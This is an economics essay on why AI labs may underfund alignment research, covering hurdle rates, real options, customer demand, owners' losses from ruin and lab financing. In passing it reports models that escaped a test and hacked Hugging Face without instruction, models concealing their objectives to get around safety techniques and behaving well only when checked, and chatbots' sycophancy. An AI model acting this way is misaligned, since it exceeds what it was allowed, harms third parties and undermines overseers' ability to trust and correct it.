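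Some alignment research may warrant a low discount rate. An accident that hurts only one lab doesn't justify one, because investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. The low rate applies if the trouble is widespread. Suppose an AI accident caused a crash across the stock market, and customers moved to whichever lab could show that its models were safe. Research that allowed a lab to show this would bring in money when its investors most needed it.

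Other alignment research may pay off mainly in good times. Methods for supervising very capable models, for example, might be most valuable in a world that such models have already made rich. An ordinary discount rate, or even a high one, would then be appropriate. In a standard climate model, climate damage is also greater if the world becomes richer, and its beta is close to 1. Gollier points out that many economists mistakenly discounted this damage as if it had nothing to do with economic growth.

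#### If the lab is ruined

The owners of a lab may also collect nothing in the bad state. Suppose the accident leaves the lab owing $60 more than it owns. If its research then brings in $100, creditors take the first $60 and the owners keep $40, which is worth $7.6 to them today, slightly less than the $8.5 that the lab calculated with its hurdle rate. If the lab owed at least $100 more than it owned, the research would be worth nothing to them.

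Lenders who understood this might offer the lab cheaper loans if it agreed to do the research. The potential victims of an accident cannot make such a bargain, so the lab would still ignore the benefit to them.

The objection is weaker for research that saves the lab from ruin. If the lab would otherwise fail in the bad state, and the research keeps it in business with shares worth $100, the owners do receive the $100. So the low rate is right for the owners only if they will still have a stake in the lab after the accident.

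### Research done in stages

A lab may also undervalue a project by treating it as a single commitment. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of bringing in $300 million. Ignoring discounting, the expected receipts are $60 million, so the lab expects to lose $40 million and should refuse. Now suppose that a $10 million pilot would reveal beforehand whether the programme will succeed. Four times out of five, the lab spends $10 million and stops. Otherwise it goes on to spend the $100 million and receives $300 million. Its expected gain is

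0.2 × (300 − 100) − 10 = $30 million

The pilot gives the lab an option, which is the right but not the obligation to continue. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a theory of investment from this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It applies to spending that a firm cannot recover, such as researchers' salaries. In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (1995), they explain that the usual NPV calculation compares investing today with never investing, although most firms could also wait and invest next year. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to learn more first. The value of that chance is part of the cost of investing, so a positive NPV is not enough to justify going ahead immediately.

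Greater uncertainty makes it more attractive to delay a large commitment, but it can be a reason to hurry with research that reveals information or makes later investments possible. Dixit and Pindyck thought option value might explain why managers set hurdle rates so far above the cost of capital. These managers, whom critics called short-sighted, may have understood the value of keeping their options open.

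Whether a lab should start now or wait depends on how it would learn more. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work, from uncertainty about outside conditions such as the price of labour. In his example of technical uncertainty, a project pays $2.80 once complete. The first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, the firm needs a second phase costing $4. The expected total cost is $3, so a firm committed to finishing would lose 20 cents on average. But the firm can stop if it needs the second phase, so starting is worth 0.5 × $2.80 − $1, or 40 cents.

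In his example of outside uncertainty, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents. If the firm waits and invests only if the cost falls, its expected gain is 60 cents, so waiting is better even though the project is already profitable.

Alignment research involves both kinds of uncertainty. A lab has to test a training method to find out whether it works, so it has a reason to run the experiment now. How quickly automated researchers will become cheaper depends mostly on other work, so the lab may do better to wait before hiring a large team. But if it waits, the models that the research was meant for may arrive before the research is finished, or a rival may move first, as in Tan's option game.

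#### One rate for every stage

A single hurdle rate can be wrong for staged research even if the lab takes the option into account. In an example from Pindyck's *Lectures on Real Options* (2008), a first phase costs $125 and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the firm can invest a further $1,000 after one year to earn $250 a year indefinitely. By then most of the risk is over, so the firm discounts these earnings at 10%, and the second phase has an NPV of $1,500. Before the first phase, its expected value is half that, $750. Even if the firm discounts the $750 at 30% for the year's wait, the whole project is worth $452 today.

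A firm that used a 30% discount rate throughout would value earnings of $250 a year at $833. It would not spend $1,000 to get them even after the first phase had succeeded, so it would have no reason to start.

#### Unreliable pilots

A pilot is worth much less if its result is unreliable. Suppose the $10 million pilot in the example is right only 80% of the time, whether the programme would succeed or fail. A positive result then means that the programme has an even chance of success, and the lab's expected gain falls from $30 million to $6 million. If the pilot is right 70% of the time, the lab expects to lose $6 million. The pilot has to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth its cost.

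The returns on alignment research can be hard to calculate because a cheap experiment on small models may be weak evidence of whether a method will work on the models that matter. For example, the best method from Anthropic's small experiments with automated researchers brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

#### What firms do in practice

A high hurdle rate can still be a reasonable rule of thumb for large commitments. McDonald calculated how much of the value of its option to wait a firm keeps if it uses a simple rule instead of calculating the best time to invest. In one case, the cost of capital is 12% and the project's cash flow is not expected to grow but fluctuates by about 30% a year. The firm should wait until the project is worth 1.63 times its cost, which is equivalent to a hurdle rate of 19.6%. But any hurdle rate between about 16% and 25% preserves at least 90%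 of the option's value, and waiting too long usually loses less value than investing too early. McDonald did not model projects that a firm can abandon partway through, so his result does not justify a high hurdle rate for pilots.

Some companies seem to act on option value without calculating it. *CFO* magazine reported that only 11.4% of finance chiefs at large American companies said they used formal option methods in a 2002 survey. Yet *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (2003), a study of pharmaceutical patents, found that firms' research investments were consistent with option theory. If AI labs behave like drug companies, they already fund many cheap experiments that would look unprofitable if they required a full commitment.

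### Projects that a fixed hurdle rate excludes

If a lab discounts everything at a rate that suits capability research, it will wrongly turn down alignment research that protects its income in a general crisis. In the example, it makes this mistake whenever the insurance asset costs between $8.5 and $19.0. The error affects capability research less, because capability research tends to earn most in good times. The error is therefore one of the few ways a single hurdle rate can favour capability research over alignment research that is no slower.

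The same lab would be right to refuse alignment work that pays off mainly in a boom and returns less than 18.1%, such as improvements to a product that sells well only when businesses are expanding. It would also serve its owners, though perhaps not society, by refusing research whose benefits would go to creditors or victims after the lab failed.

A lab that evaluates each research programme as a single commitment will wrongly reject programmes that it could test with a cheap, reliable pilot. Labs do run some of these pilots, as Anthropic did with its cheap experiment with automated researchers. The mistake is more likely when a pilot needs a commercial model and the production training system, because the pilot is then expensive and hard to distinguish from a full commitment. A lab would be right to refuse an untested $100 million programme, or to postpone a programme that will soon be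 much cheaper if the lab loses little by waiting.

Once a reliable pilot has succeeded, technical uncertainty is no longer a reason for the lab to hold back. If the lab still does not fund the larger programme, and has no reason to expect lower costs soon, the more likely obstacles are a shortage of chips or a low capture share.

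## Whether labs fund too little alignment research

The four explanations so far would matter little if labs already funded enough alignment research. They might, because customers pay more for models that behave well, and the owners of a large lab could lose hundreds of billions of dollars if an accident ruined it. But these incentives are stronger for some kinds of research than for others, and outsiders have only poor measures of what labs do.

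### What customers pay for

A lab can profit from safety work even if its models' failures don't harm it directly. Tsoy gives the example of several travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots on one company's language model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model saves the agency money, so the agency will pay more for it.

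Tsoy's model has four steps. The AI company, or provider, first decides how much safety training to give its language model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can then pay for further safety training on its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. At each step, everyone makes the choice that earns them the most, knowing how the later steps will go.

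An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety training examples the provider uses, and k is the number the agency adds. The cost would fall to a with perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents if nobody does additional training. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. If β is 1, doubling the total training (the sum in brackets) halves the cost of accidents.

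An agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Fewer accidents save the agency money, and its lower costs also let it take customers from the other agencies. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch, so a cut in costs is worth more to the agency than to the industry, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ = 0.8, the factor is 3.7. If β is 1, the agencies end up with 1.9 times as much total training as would maximize the industry's profit, and 9% more than would be best for the whole market, customers included. If their services are less alike (γ = 0.5), they still have 1.5 times as much as is best for the industry, but 3% less than is best for the market.

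Tsoy's measure of what is best for the market leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to customers. Including that harm raises the best level of training if training can prevent most of it. If much of the harm would remain, including it may lower the best level, because safer chatbots sell more, which leads to more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

The provider has a weaker incentive because, although its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, the provider has to share the benefit with the agencies when it negotiates fees. Suppose there are ten agencies, and each saves √x million dollars on its own training if the provider spends x million. The total benefit after costs is greatest if the provider spends $25 million, which saves the agencies $50 million in total. If the provider receives only half of the savings, its own profit is greatest when it spends $6.25 million.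 The agencies would be willing to pay it to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to spend.

In this example, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so the chatbots are equally safe but the total cost is higher. The provider's low spending makes the chatbots less safe only if the best amount of provider training is more than the agencies would otherwise arrange for themselves. Rivalry between the agencies also raises what they will pay for a safer model, so the provider does not always spend too little.

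Tsoy argues that agencies with an alternative supplier would pay lower fees but that spending on safety would stay the same, as long as switching suppliers is costly enough to leave each provider some profit. Transferring part of the agencies' existing liability for accidents to the provider would not help either, because the provider would raise its fees.

Tsoy's model is a strong argument that labs do not underfund research on everyday errors. It covers failures that become steadily rarer with more training, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that customers can do some of the work themselves. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it cannot compensate if the lab does not know how to tell whether its model is concealing its aims. Tsoy's model also has no delay between spending and savings,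 so the lab's required return does not affect the result.

### What the owners stand to lose

Even if customers will not pay to prevent catastrophes, a lab's owners might want to, because a ruined lab is worth nothing to them. Suppose a firm pays its owners c a year for as long as it survives. If they require a return of r, and the chance of ruin each year is h, the firm is worth

c/(r + h)

The chance of ruin therefore acts like an addition to the discount rate. If research cuts h from 2% to 1%, the firm's value rises by 9.1% when r is 10%, from 8.33c to 9.09c. When r is 25%, the value rises by only 3.8%, because owners who require a higher return place less value on the distant years that a safer firm is more likely to reach.

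PitchBook (2026) valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026. With these invented values of h, halving the risk would be worth $88 billion to Anthropic's owners if they required a 10% return, and $37 billion if they required 25%. Few investments in alignment research could cost that much.

But one lab controls only part of h. A lab can go bankrupt for ordinary business reasons, and an accident at a competitor could lead governments to shut down the whole industry. Suppose AI accidents account for one percentage point of the 2%, and four labs contribute equally to that point. If one lab halves its contribution, h falls only from 2% to 1.875%. The table shows what each reduction is worth to the owners of a lab valued at $965 billion today, including when the research takes eight years to take effect.

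| Effect of the research | Gain if owners require 10% | Gain if owners require 25% |
|---|---|---|
| h falls to 1% now | $88 billion | $37 billion |
| h falls to 1% after 8 years | $35 billion | $5.3 billion |
| h falls to 1.875% now | $10 billion | $4.5 billion |
| h falls to 1.875% after 8 years | $4.0 billion | $0.6 billion |

The required return matters most when the benefit is delayed. In the first row of the table, owners who require a 10% return value an immediate reduction in risk 2.4 times as highly as owners who require 25%. If the reduction comes after eight years, they value it 6.6 times as highly.

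If a lab has to pay every year to keep the risk down, its owners should be willing to pay at most the firm's value multiplied by the fall in h. For a fall of one percentage point, that is $9.65 billion a year. For a fall of 0.125 points, it is $1.2 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, so $1.2 billion is less than 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate. If all four labs halved their contributions to the risk, h would fall by half a point, and the same owners would gain up to $4.8 billion a year. A lab that acts alone therefore counts only a quarter of the benefit its owners would get if every lab did the same.

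The actual risk could be lower or higher than in the example. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If we assume, for illustration, that this risk is spread evenly over twenty years, it would be 0.5% to 1.4% a year from all labs' AI combined.

This argument also assumes that investors account for the chance of ruin when they value the lab, although Keynes doubted that most of them look that far ahead. Still, the calculation suggests that if alignment research works, a large lab should spend heavily on it for its owners' sake alone. A lab that spends much less harms its own investors as well as the public.

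### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic says it has found a commercial reason to work on safety. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses when PitchBook assessed the company. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% of organizations named reliability and hallucinations (invented facts) as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

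These customers want a model that gets facts right and keeps their data private. Alignment research on today's models helps with accuracy, but a company that complains about invented facts is not asking for research on supervising systems more capable than people. The survey also records what organizations worry about, which may differ from what they will pay for.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety to investors mainly as part of the company's purpose. It explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". A company would have less need for a legal form that lets it forgo profit if it expected customers to pay for all its safety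 work.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus was written to play down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it treats most alignment problems as routine. This is one critic's interpretation, and a prospectus is written to sell shares and avoid lawsuits. But if he is right, Anthropic expects investors to like safety work that helps sales and to be wary of safety work that costs money.

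The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) describes a paradox in Anthropic's pitch, since investors' money will pay for ever more powerful models. The pitch makes commercial sense if each generation of models is both more useful and better behaved than the last. In that case, Anthropic's sales of reliable models do not show how much customers value alignment, because customers buy capability and good behaviour in one product.

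A company can also lose customers because of its principles. Nolan reports that President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the prospectus, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. The dispute was about what people may do with a model, not whether the model pursues the right goals, so it is only indirect evidence about the market for alignment. But it shows that a large buyer may punish a lab for caution instead of rewarding it.

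### Demand after the Hugging Face incident

Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face without instruction from OpenAI's staff. Some people argue that the incident has permanently raised the commercial value of safety work. Few customers had seen a model escape its developer's control before then, but afterwards any customer could ask a lab how it would prevent a repeat, and a lab without a good answer might lose business.

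OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident within weeks and accepted real costs in doing so. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that in August the company strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models, citing the growing risks from their hacking abilities. Its costly new monitoring dates from the same month.

But most of the new demand seems to be for cybersecurity. Perrigo reported that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for defending computer systems. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reported that by September startups were more concerned about cybersecurity than about existential risk, and AI model makers were trying to earn money from security products. A customer who is afraid of being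 hacked by AI can buy better defences even if no one finds out why the models misbehaved.

Part of the harm from the incident also fell on Hugging Face, which had not chosen to take the risk. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and the full records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported them in late July. If a lab does not have to compensate its victims, an accident raises the lab's return on alignment research only through damage to its reputation and the threat of new laws.

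Demand that depends on incidents may also be self-limiting. Visible failures frighten customers, labs fix the kind of failure that customers have seen, and the pressure fades as incidents become rarer. Research that prevents a first catastrophe never benefits from this pressure, because no earlier failure has frightened anyone. Charities that pay for alignment research face the same problem. If they fund work that a lab would soon have done for commercial reasons, the lab can spend less, as the agencies in Tsoy's model do less training when the provider does more.

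### Measures of the labs' effort

Outsiders have tried to estimate how much safety work labs do by counting staff and publications and by grading policies. None of these methods measures money or computing power directly, and most cover safety in general rather than alignment.

#### Staff

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people at AI companies who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats about 300 people. She also wrote that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

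Job titles are a poor guide to who does alignment research. Engineers outside the safety team do some of it when they train the next product to follow instructions, and a safety team may spend much of its time on defences against misuse. A headcount also leaves out computing power, which could be the larger expense. If 300 researchers cost $1 million each a year, the total is $300 million, but it rises to $3.3 billion if each also uses $10 million worth of computing power. A headcount would miss automated researchers too, such as the nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's experiment.

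#### Publications

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help decide from titles and abstracts which papers were about safety and reliability, and counted 383 among the companies' 2,157 papers. Because many papers had authors from several institutions, they also divided the credit for each paper, so that one with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this method, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

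The 16% is very weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs this question most concerns. After the adjustment, they have 64 and 62 of the 1,527 corporate papers, while Google DeepMind has 969. The count also weights a short research post the same as a paper that changed the industry. OpenAI's best-known paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be in the data only as an earlier version.

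Publications also give an inaccurate picture of labs' research. Labs keep much of their capability research secret from competitors, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published work than of their total research. Google DeepMind, however, publishes a great deal of scientific work that has little to do with its commercial language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications. Strauss and colleagues noted a decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. If labs cut back mainly on capability papers, the safety share of publications would rise without any new safety research.

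An informal count of publications on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to 2025 missed the separate blog where Anthropic's alignment team publishes much of its work. A language model sorted the items by title, and the share of safety work appeared to rise at OpenAI and fall at Anthropic. The apparent fall may have come from where Anthropic published rather than from what it studied.

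#### Grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the industry's weakest category. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds.

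The grades reflect what companies publish and promise more than what they spend. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, so a secretive company could get a lower grade than an open one that does the same work. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models for others to modify, since customers can then add their own safety controls. The findings about existential safety and broken promises are more useful than the overall grades, but neither shows how much a lab would have to spend to improve.

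#### Computing power

A lab's spending on computing power for alignment research would be a much better measure, but public figures are rare. The most specific are estimates for OpenAI's Superalignment team, but they cover only that team, which no longer exists. The 5% for safety research in Gan's main scenario is an assumption.

Labs may find it hard to reliably measure their own spending on alignment research, because the same training run can make a model both more capable and better aligned. An accountant could reasonably count the whole run as alignment research or none of it.

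Even an exact figure for labs' spending would not be enough to show whether they spend too little, because that depends on what additional research would achieve. Most of Jones's cases would justify far more spending than any of these measures suggests, but they rest on assumptions about how much that research would achieve.

The labs' leaders have given some indirect evidence of a shortfall. In September 2026, as The Business Times noted, Amodei and his counterparts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for a slowdown in AI development to focus on safety. They would have little reason to ask for this if they thought customers and investors already rewarded enough safety work. Their request suggests that each lab would do more safety work if its competitors did too. It doesn't show how large the shortfall is, and the labs would also have a financial reason to want a slower race, since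 it would save them money.

### Which research the market funds

Tsoy's results support Trout's view that competition deals with frequent failures that customers notice, such as invented facts and careless legal advice. They even suggest that competing firms might spend too much on preventing such errors. A claim that labs under-invest in alignment should therefore exclude work on preventing them.

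Some frequent failures please the customer, though. A user may enjoy flattery, and a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence may keep its subscribers longer. Strauss and colleagues found only six corporate papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none from companies or universities on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. Labs may do more of this research than they publish, since findings about harm could help people who sue them. Anthropic, for example, included sycophancy among the failures it assigned to its automated researcher. But labs have less commercial incentive to fix these failures than to fix invented facts, at least when the user is a member of the public rather than a business that needs correct answers.

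Labs also have a growing reason to align the models they use themselves. Anthropic states in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. The lab itself bears much of the harm when a model it uses does bad work. As staff hand over tasks they cannot easily check, methods for supervising very capable models become useful immediately. Some research that once seemed likely to earn a return only in the distant future may now earn one within a year or two.

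This incentive covers only failures that the lab can detect. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". If a model behaves well whenever anyone is checking, customers have nothing to complain about and the lab can sell it at full price. Research that exposes such a model brings in no new customers and may delay a release. A lab that expects to rely on the model for its own research still has reason to fund this work, but it would have to worry about the problem without clear evidence of it.

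Labs have the least commercial reason to fund research on rare catastrophes and on systems that are still many years away. Customers cannot tell which lab does it better, and the owners of a single lab get only part of the benefit of the reduced risk, possibly after a long wait. Labs do some of it anyway. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus on aligning and testing models partly to commercial motives and partly to a long-standing concern about existential risk among people in the field. The amount of this research a lab does therefore depends heavily on its leaders' beliefs and their freedom to act on them. At Anthropic, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share sale, so other shareholders could not easily stop them from funding research that no customer would pay for.

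## Whether a lower required return would change what labs fund

Lowering a lab's hurdle rate to its cost of capital changes its decision on a project only when the rate of return the lab itself expects from the project (its marginal efficiency of capital, or MEC) lies between those two rates.

### When the hurdle rate is the obstacle

Let r be the lab's cost of capital and h its hurdle rate. As before, the project costs C and produces a benefit of B in year T, of which the lab captures a share s. At its cost of capital, the lab would accept the project if its receipts, sB, were at least C(1 + r)ᵀ. At its hurdle rate, it refuses if they are less than C(1 + h)ᵀ. The hurdle rate is therefore the obstacle when

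C(1 + r)ᵀ ≤ sB < C(1 + h)ᵀ

Suppose the cost of capital is 5% and the hurdle rate is 15%. For the project that costs $100 million and yields $400 million in year 8, lowering the hurdle rate to 5% would change the lab's decision only if the lab received between $148 million and $306 million, or 36.9% to 76.5% of the yield. Below that range the project would return less than the cost of capital, and above it the lab would fund the project even at the 15% hurdle rate.

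If the benefit comes in year 2, the range shrinks to between 27.6% and 33.1%. The top of the range is ((1 + h)/(1 + r))ᵀ times the bottom, whatever the project costs or is worth. With these two rates, that ratio is 2.07 for an eight-year wait and 1.20 for a two-year wait. Real companies usually have a smaller gap between the two rates. With the averages from Gormsen and Huber's data, 8.4% and 11.5%, the range is 47.7% to 59.7% for year 8 and 29.4% to 31.1% for year 2.

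All these ranges lie above the rough 24% capture share that Lucking and colleagues' estimates imply for American firms, but they move down if the research is worth more. If the benefit in year 8 were $1 billion, the 15% hurdle rate would be the obstacle for capture shares between 14.8% and 30.6%, a range that includes 24%. If the $1 billion came in year 2, the range would be 11.0% to 13.2%, and a lab that captured 24% would fund the project. So a low capture share doesn't rule out the hurdle-rate explanation, but that explanation requires the benefit to be many years away.

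### Shorter forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters now expect the wait to be short. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A lab that agreed would expect research on supervising such AI to pay off within a year or two.

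With a two-year wait, a lab that captures 40% of the $400 million has an MEC of 26.5% and easily clears a 15% hurdle. A lab that captures 20% has an MEC of minus 10.6%, and no cut in its hurdle rate will help. It would take a 75% hurdle to discount a payoff two years away as heavily as a 15% hurdle discounts one eight years away. Investors who expected explosive economic growth might demand higher returns than they do now, but 75% is far above even the 31% that venture capitalists reported.

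Research can also be worthless to a lab that expects to need the results before they are ready. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If a method takes eight years to develop and the models that need it arrive in two, it comes too late to earn the lab anything, and a lower required return would not make it worth funding. A long slowdown might, but the lab would then face a long wait for its earnings, so the required return would matter again.

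These forecasts affect investment only if the people who run and finance the labs believe them, and investors seem to be looking somewhat further ahead. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumes annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. For a benefit four years away, the 15% hurdle would still be the obstacle for projects with capture shares between 30.4% and 43.7%.

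### Whether money is scarce

A lab might require a high return because it cannot raise enough money for everything it wants to do. The two largest independent labs have raised a great deal. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If Anthropic sold new shares at that valuation to pay for the $100 million project, its existing owners would give up about 0.01% of the company.

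Yet Anthropic has promised far more than it has raised, mostly to suppliers of computing power. The company's amended share-sale filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, about 13 times a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money.

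The same filing showed slower growth and a return to an operating loss, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of spending on short-term computing contracts. An extra $250 million a quarter for alignment research would have made the third-quarter loss 44% larger. A company about to sell shares to the public might want to avoid a larger loss, even if the research were a good investment.

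Still, a lab that was desperately short of money would not have spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Chips seem to be the scarcer resource. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve computing capacity for existing ones. Cheaper capital would not have helped either company much until it could use the money to get more chips.

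OpenAI could run short of money sooner than Anthropic. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. At that pace, the $122 billion it raised in March would cover its losses for less than three years. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged since September and almost a fifth below its forecast. American stock futures fell 2.6% on the news. If investors lost confidence, OpenAI would not have enough cash for all its projects, and research that paid off after the money ran out would be an obvious thing to cut.

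#### What the labs' financing reveals about required returns

We can't infer the return a lab's investors require from its share price alone. Suppose Anthropic's revenue reaches $400 billion in four years. An investor who bought at a $965 billion valuation and required 10% a year would need the company to be worth $1.4 trillion by then, or 3.5 times its revenue. An investor who required 25% would need $2.4 trillion, or 5.9 times. Both could pay the same price today if the second were more optimistic about what the company will be worth.

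The interest rate on a lab's debt is also a poor guide to the return investors should require on alignment research. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's specialized AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom would support part of the chips' resale value. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could recover money from the chips. An alignment project that fails leaves nothing to sell, so investors should want a higher return on it than lenders want on the chips.

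It would help if labs stated their hurdle rates, as the companies in Gormsen and Huber's data did. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, so analysts may soon be able to ask its managers what hurdle rate they use.

A listing could also lower a lab's cost of capital, because shareholders accept a lower return on an investment they can easily sell. Suppose Anthropic's investors require a 20% return now and would require 12% after a listing. If the $400 million project's benefit came in year 8, the lab would reject the project at 20% even if it captured the entire benefit. At 12%, it would accept if it captured at least 62%. If the benefit came in year 2, the necessary share would fall only from 36% to 31%.

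#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not have to raise money from outside investors because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which can pay for research out of its advertising profits. If expensive outside money were the main obstacle to slow alignment research, Google DeepMind should fund more of it, relative to its size, than OpenAI or Anthropic.

There is little sign that Alphabet's lower cost of capital leads it to fund more alignment research, though the evidence is weak. Google DeepMind did no better than OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, which is a poor measure of spending. Alphabet's managers may also set hurdle rates above the company's cost of capital, as many large firms do. An alignment team at Google DeepMind also competes for chips with buyers outside the company. In the deal that Augment describes, the chips that Anthropic would lease come from Google, so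 each chip that Alphabet keeps for alignment research is one it could have sold.

### Public-benefit status and founder control

So far, the lab has counted only its own receipts. A company whose leaders care about the benefit to others can apply Keynes's rule differently. Suppose the directors count each dollar of benefit to other people as w dollars of benefit to the lab. The lab then accepts the project if

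(s + w(1 − s))B ≥ C(1 + r)ᵀ

where r is now whatever return the directors require. In the base example, a lab that captures 20% of the benefit loses money at any positive rate. With a required return of 5%, it would still accept the project if its directors valued a dollar for others at 21 cents or more. At 10% they would have to value it at 42 cents, and at 15% at 71 cents.

Concern for others can therefore make a lab's decision depend on the required return when it otherwise would not. If the directors value a dollar of benefit to others at 30 cents, the lab acts as if it captured 44% of the project's benefit. It then accepts the project at a required return of 5% and refuses it at 15%. A lower required return should change more decisions at a lab with a public mission than at an otherwise similar lab without one.

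As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can reason this way, but its directors remain free to choose a w close to zero. Anthropic's registration statement describes two further protections for the mission. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in the election of the other directors. The special shares that give the trust and the founders these powers carry no claim on profits.

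Founders who control the votes can protect a decision to speed up as well as one to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. He thinks this works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Founders who believe that leading helps in this way might use their freedom from shareholders to fund more capability research.

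Part of the Race to the Top is self-interest. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. A lab that attracts better staff through its safety work captures that benefit itself, so its private return on the work is higher than the return from sales alone.

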